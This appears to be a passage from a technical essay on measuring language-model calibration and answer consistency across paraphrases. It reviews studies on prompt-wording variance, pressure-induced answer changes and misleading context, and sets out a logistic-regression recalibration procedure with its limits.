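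total variance = average variance within problems + variance between the problems' accuracies

They also define paraphrastic consistency, the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. It equals one minus twice the average variance in correctness within problems.

A model with 80% accuracy could get every paraphrase right on 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest, for a consistency of 1. It could also get 80% of the paraphrases right on every problem, for a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

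Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 and its consistency is 0.90. The variance within problems is then 0.05, out of a total of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other 0.11 is 69% of the total, which is also the correlation between the results on two paraphrases of the same problem. By the formula for the effective number, 2,000 answers from 100 problems with 20 paraphrases each are equivalent to about 142 independent answers. Adding claims is usually better than adding paraphrases for measuring accuracy or calibration.

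Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, provide a fuller breakdown, although for a different behaviour. They asked five models questions about images and had the user assert a wrong answer. Then they recorded whether the model adopted it. The user applied five kinds of pressure, such as a bare statement or a claim to be an expert, and the researchers wrote each kind in four wordings. They estimated how much each source contributed to the variation, in log-odds:

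| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Question | 2.26 |
| Model | 1.43 |
| Kind of pressure | 0.94 |
| Wording | 0.45 |

If the chance of adopting the wrong answer starts at 50%, one standard deviation of wording raises it to 61%, and one standard deviation between questions raises it to 91%. Wording accounts for only about 2.5% of the total variance (the sum of the squared standard deviations) from the four sources.

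Islam and colleagues reworded the user's assertion but not the question, and rewording the question might have had a larger effect. The differences between questions aren't necessarily errors, since a model may have good reason to hold firm on some answers and not others. But a researcher who kept to one question, one model and one kind of pressure and varied only the wording would have missed nearly all the variation in this behaviour.

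### How the choice of paraphrases sets the spread

The measured spread depends on which paraphrases are used as well as on the model. In the same study, the bare statement "It's" followed by the wrong answer led models to adopt that answer in 47.3% of cases. With the other three wordings of the statement, the rate was between 62.5% and 68.3%. Without the shortest wording, the range would have been 6 points instead of 21.

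Rules for accepting paraphrases have a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and kept only those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini and a separate classifier then checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The limit on shared words removes near-copies, which probably raises the spread, while the meaning checks remove altered questions, which probably lowers it. Changing either threshold could therefore change the spread even if the model stayed the same. When people checked about 1,250 of the pairs, agreement was 92% to 98% depending on the dataset, so a few paraphrases may still have asked something different.

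The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is defined. On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, while a wrong answer and a refusal counted as a conflict. With GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, taking the most common grade across phrasings changed accuracy by only 2.3 points, but 39.8% of questions had conflicting grades. Across all models and tests, conflicts affected up to 47% of questions, although accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less.

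The same change to a prompt can also affect one readout much more than another. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows, for two of these methods, how often the result for Mistral-7B stayed the same after a change to the prompt that didn't alter the question's meaning.

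| Change to the prompt | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 89% | 87% |
| Typing errors | 86% | 86% |
| Shuffled answer options | 75% | 76% |
| One worked example added | 99% | 63% |

Of the prompt changes, adding a worked example affected token probability the least and stated confidence the most. A model therefore has no single spread that a researcher could convert into a level of calibration.

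### Steady confidence with good and bad calibration

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) come close to finding real examples of the invented models. They applied ten methods of estimating confidence to 11 language models. To measure robustness, they wrote the instructions in ten ways, took the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers, and subtracted its average from one. A robustness of 0.98 therefore means confidence typically varied by about two percentage points.

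These are the averages for four of the methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Method | Robustness | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Score from the attention heads | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

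Stated confidence and the attention score were almost equally steady under rewording, but one had an ECE of 0.61 and the other 0.05. The trained classifier was the least steady of the ten methods, yet it had the best Brier score and AUROC. Choosing a method by its steadiness would have ruled out the classifier, which was the most useful method on this test.

A simulation in the same paper helps explain why steady confidence is easy to achieve. One method in it gives every answer a confidence of 50%, which is as steady and as uninformative as the constant 0.7 in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's example. Stated confidence can also be steady simply because a model nearly always gives the same high number.

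The experiment is limited evidence about paired probes because Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions, not the questions. For example, they changed "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also left out wordings that changed the answer, which are the cases a paraphrase test is designed to find. They excluded methods that use agreement between answers as the confidence score, so the results don't contradict the finding that such agreement can rank answers.

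Confidence can even stay the same while the answer changes. When Zhao and colleagues added a worked example to Mistral-7B's prompts, the token-probability method's classification of whether the model knew the answer stayed the same for 99% of questions. But the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions classed as known both with and without the example. Two different answers to one of these questions can't both be right, so the method must have classed some wrong answers as known.

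*Causal Understanding by LLMs* compares average accuracy instead of the spread for each claim. Seven models sorted sentences from medical research into four types of causal claim. Each model's accuracy on the original sentences was within 1.3 percentage points of its accuracy on paraphrases, but the models' ECEs ranged from 0.067 to 0.564. Qwen-7b-base gave most of its answers a confidence above 95% and got 32.8% of them right. Comparing averages gives weaker evidence, because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. A model that guesses at random among the four types will also score about 25% whatever the wording.

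### Answers that hold until the context changes

An answer that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model consistently gave the right answer, Marcelo Viana, until the researchers told it that other AI agents had answered Jacob Palis.

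The researchers suggest testing a fact together with its neighbours, which are related facts that someone who really knew the answer would probably also know. Their neighbour-consistency score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If the model always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 50% and 40% of samples, the score is (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/4) = 0.65. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is zero.

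In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores and the 35% with the lowest. Across four models, when other agents' messages pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring questions and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones. Ordinary consistency could not have separated these questions, because the model had answered all of them correctly every time. But the neighbour score needs an answer key for the related facts, and it may work partly because it measures how familiar a model is with the subject.

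This study measured consistency as agreement between repeated samples of one wording, so it doesn't show that answers stable across paraphrases are equally fragile. In a smaller but more relevant experiment in the paper, the researchers taught Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 100 facts it had previously got wrong, using paraphrases and stylistic variants of each fact. Accuracy reached 92.4% but averaged only 30.9% under misleading context. When they instead trained the model to keep its answers the same in different contexts, accuracy was 93.0% without the misleading context and 60.6% with it.

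On the 995 questions, using agreement as the confidence would have given 100% confidence and 100% accuracy, because the researchers selected the questions for both. The results therefore don't show bad calibration under the original conditions. But for prompts with misleading context, a confidence of 100% is 66 points too high. Calibration depends on the model, the readout and the conditions.

### Harmless paraphrases and uninformative uncertainty

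Knowing whether an ordinary true-or-false claim was true isn't enough to work out the right probability for that single case. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial cases whose right answer is a set of probabilities. Each case gives evidence about which of three states is the real one, and the rules that generated the evidence determine the exact probability of each state.

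When the prompt was reworded, the probabilities estimated by two small OpenAI models stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of tests for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence was moved ahead of the definitions of the states, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. These tests used only 24 cases, each run twice.

Yet across the controlled cases, the entropy of the models' raw answer probabilities, a measure of their uncertainty, had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact probabilities. After Dixon fitted a correction on cases with known probabilities, the correlation for the corrected estimates was 0.742.

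A shared bias could produce this pattern. Suppose a model always adds 2 to the log-odds of one of two states. If the exact probability of that state is 50%, the model gives it 88%. If the exact probability is 12%, the model gives it 50%. The uncertain case then looks fairly settled, and the fairly settled case looks as uncertain as possible. Subtracting 2 from the model's log-odds would recover the exact probabilities, but no amount of rewording would show that 2 is the number to subtract.

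The entropy in this experiment measures uncertainty between answers to a single prompt, not spread across paraphrases, so the result doesn't test whether spread measures confidence. It does show that a readout can pass a paraphrase check even if its uncertainty levels are meaningless until someone corrects them.

Dixon also measured how much of the error in the corrected estimates came from random variation between runs. For each case, the average squared error over five repeats splits exactly into the variance among the repeats and the squared error of their average. Variation among repeats accounted for 1.79% of the error in one model and 0.72% in the other, so averaging over any number of repeats would have left nearly all of the error. If we treat the remaining 98% as a correlation of 0.98 between repeats, five repeats count as about 1.02 independent ones. These runs used the same prompt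 and settings meant to remove randomness, so paraphrases would presumably have varied more.

### Recalibrating with labelled claims

Defenders of paraphrase probes can reply that nobody has to read a probability directly from the spread. If a researcher has enough claims with known answers, the mean gap and the spread can serve as inputs to a formula fitted to the truth. One simple version is

log-odds that the positive version is true = α + (β − γ × spread) × mean gap

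The constant α removes a bias that is the same for every claim, such as a preference for the words in the positive versions. The factor β stretches or shrinks all the gaps to correct general underconfidence or overconfidence. If γ is above zero, a wider spread moves the probability closer to the level set by α.

For example, suppose the best fit is α = −0.4, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. A claim with a mean gap of 1.6 and a spread of 0.8 gets log-odds of −0.4 + 0.82 × 1.6 = 0.91, or a probability of 71%. A claim with the same mean gap and a spread of 3.0 gets log-odds of 0.56, or 64%. Converting the mean gap directly would have given 83% for both.

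The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect claims with known answers, of the same kind as those the probe will be used on. Make the positive version true in about half of them, so that α doesn't just reflect how often it is true.
2. Settle the paraphrasing method, the opposing words and the readout before looking at any results.
3. Divide the claims into a fitting set and a test set, and keep all the paraphrases of a claim in the same set. Otherwise the test would include claims that the formula had already seen in other words.
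4. Choose α, β and γ to make the known answers in the fitting set as probable as possible, which is ordinary logistic regression.
5. Calculate the ECE and Brier score on the test set, then repeat the fit without γ and compare.

The last comparison tests whether the spread is useful. If the formula with γ has a clearly better Brier score on new claims, the spread carries information about correctness that the mean gap lacks. If the scores are about the same, the researcher can ignore the spread. The result can differ between models and subjects, which may be one reason the evidence on paraphrase agreement is mixed.

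Dixon followed a similar plan, with 240 cases for fitting, 80 for choosing between specifications, 100 for setting error margins and 100 for the final test. The margins were meant to contain the exact probabilities in 90% of new cases, and did so in 94% for one model and 90% for the other. So calibration on new cases is possible, at least when they come from the same source as the old ones.

The test needs many claims. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of about 70% on each of 100 claims, and a researcher sorts them into ten groups of ten. Chance alone will make the accuracy of a typical group differ from 70% by about 11 points, so the ECE will be around 0.11 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Testing 20 paraphrases of each claim wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only 100 claims with 100 true answers.

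### Where recalibration can fail

The formula corrects a bias only if the bias is the same for every claim or varies regularly with the gap and the spread. Suppose half of the claims with a gap of 1.6 and a spread of 0.8 have that gap because the model knows the facts, and 95% of these are true. The other half have it because they contain a familiar phrase, and 55% of these are true. A well-fitted formula assigns every claim in the group a probability of 75%, which is calibrated for the group as a whole but off by 20 points for each half. If a researcher later used the probe only on claims with familiar phrasing, it would be badly overconfident. Similarly, a formula fitted to hard questions like those in SimpleQA would be underconfident on an easier test.

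Changes to the prompt can also invalidate the fit. Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds for token probability and stated confidence on 1,000 labelled questions and applied them to 1,000 others. Shuffling the answer options still changed about a quarter of the verdicts on Mistral-7B. The results hardly varied when they repeated the changes with different random choices, so chance doesn't explain the instability. In Dixon's experiment, the order of the evidence mattered more than the wording, and a researcher who had checked only paraphrases would not have known to keep the order fixed. Misleading context like the kind Xu and colleagues added would probably make the fit even less reliable. Updating the model also requires a new fit.

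The hardest problem is finding suitable labels. People most want probabilities for unsettled claims, such as whether a new drug will work, but a researcher can fit the formula only to claims with known answers. Those answers have often appeared in the model's training text. A large gap on a settled claim may therefore come from many repetitions of the answer in that text, while the same gap on an open question may come from many confident guesses. One partial solution is to fit the formula to claims settled after the model's training ended, since these were still open during training. However, there may be few such claims in any one field, and questions that get settled quickly may be easier than those that stay open.
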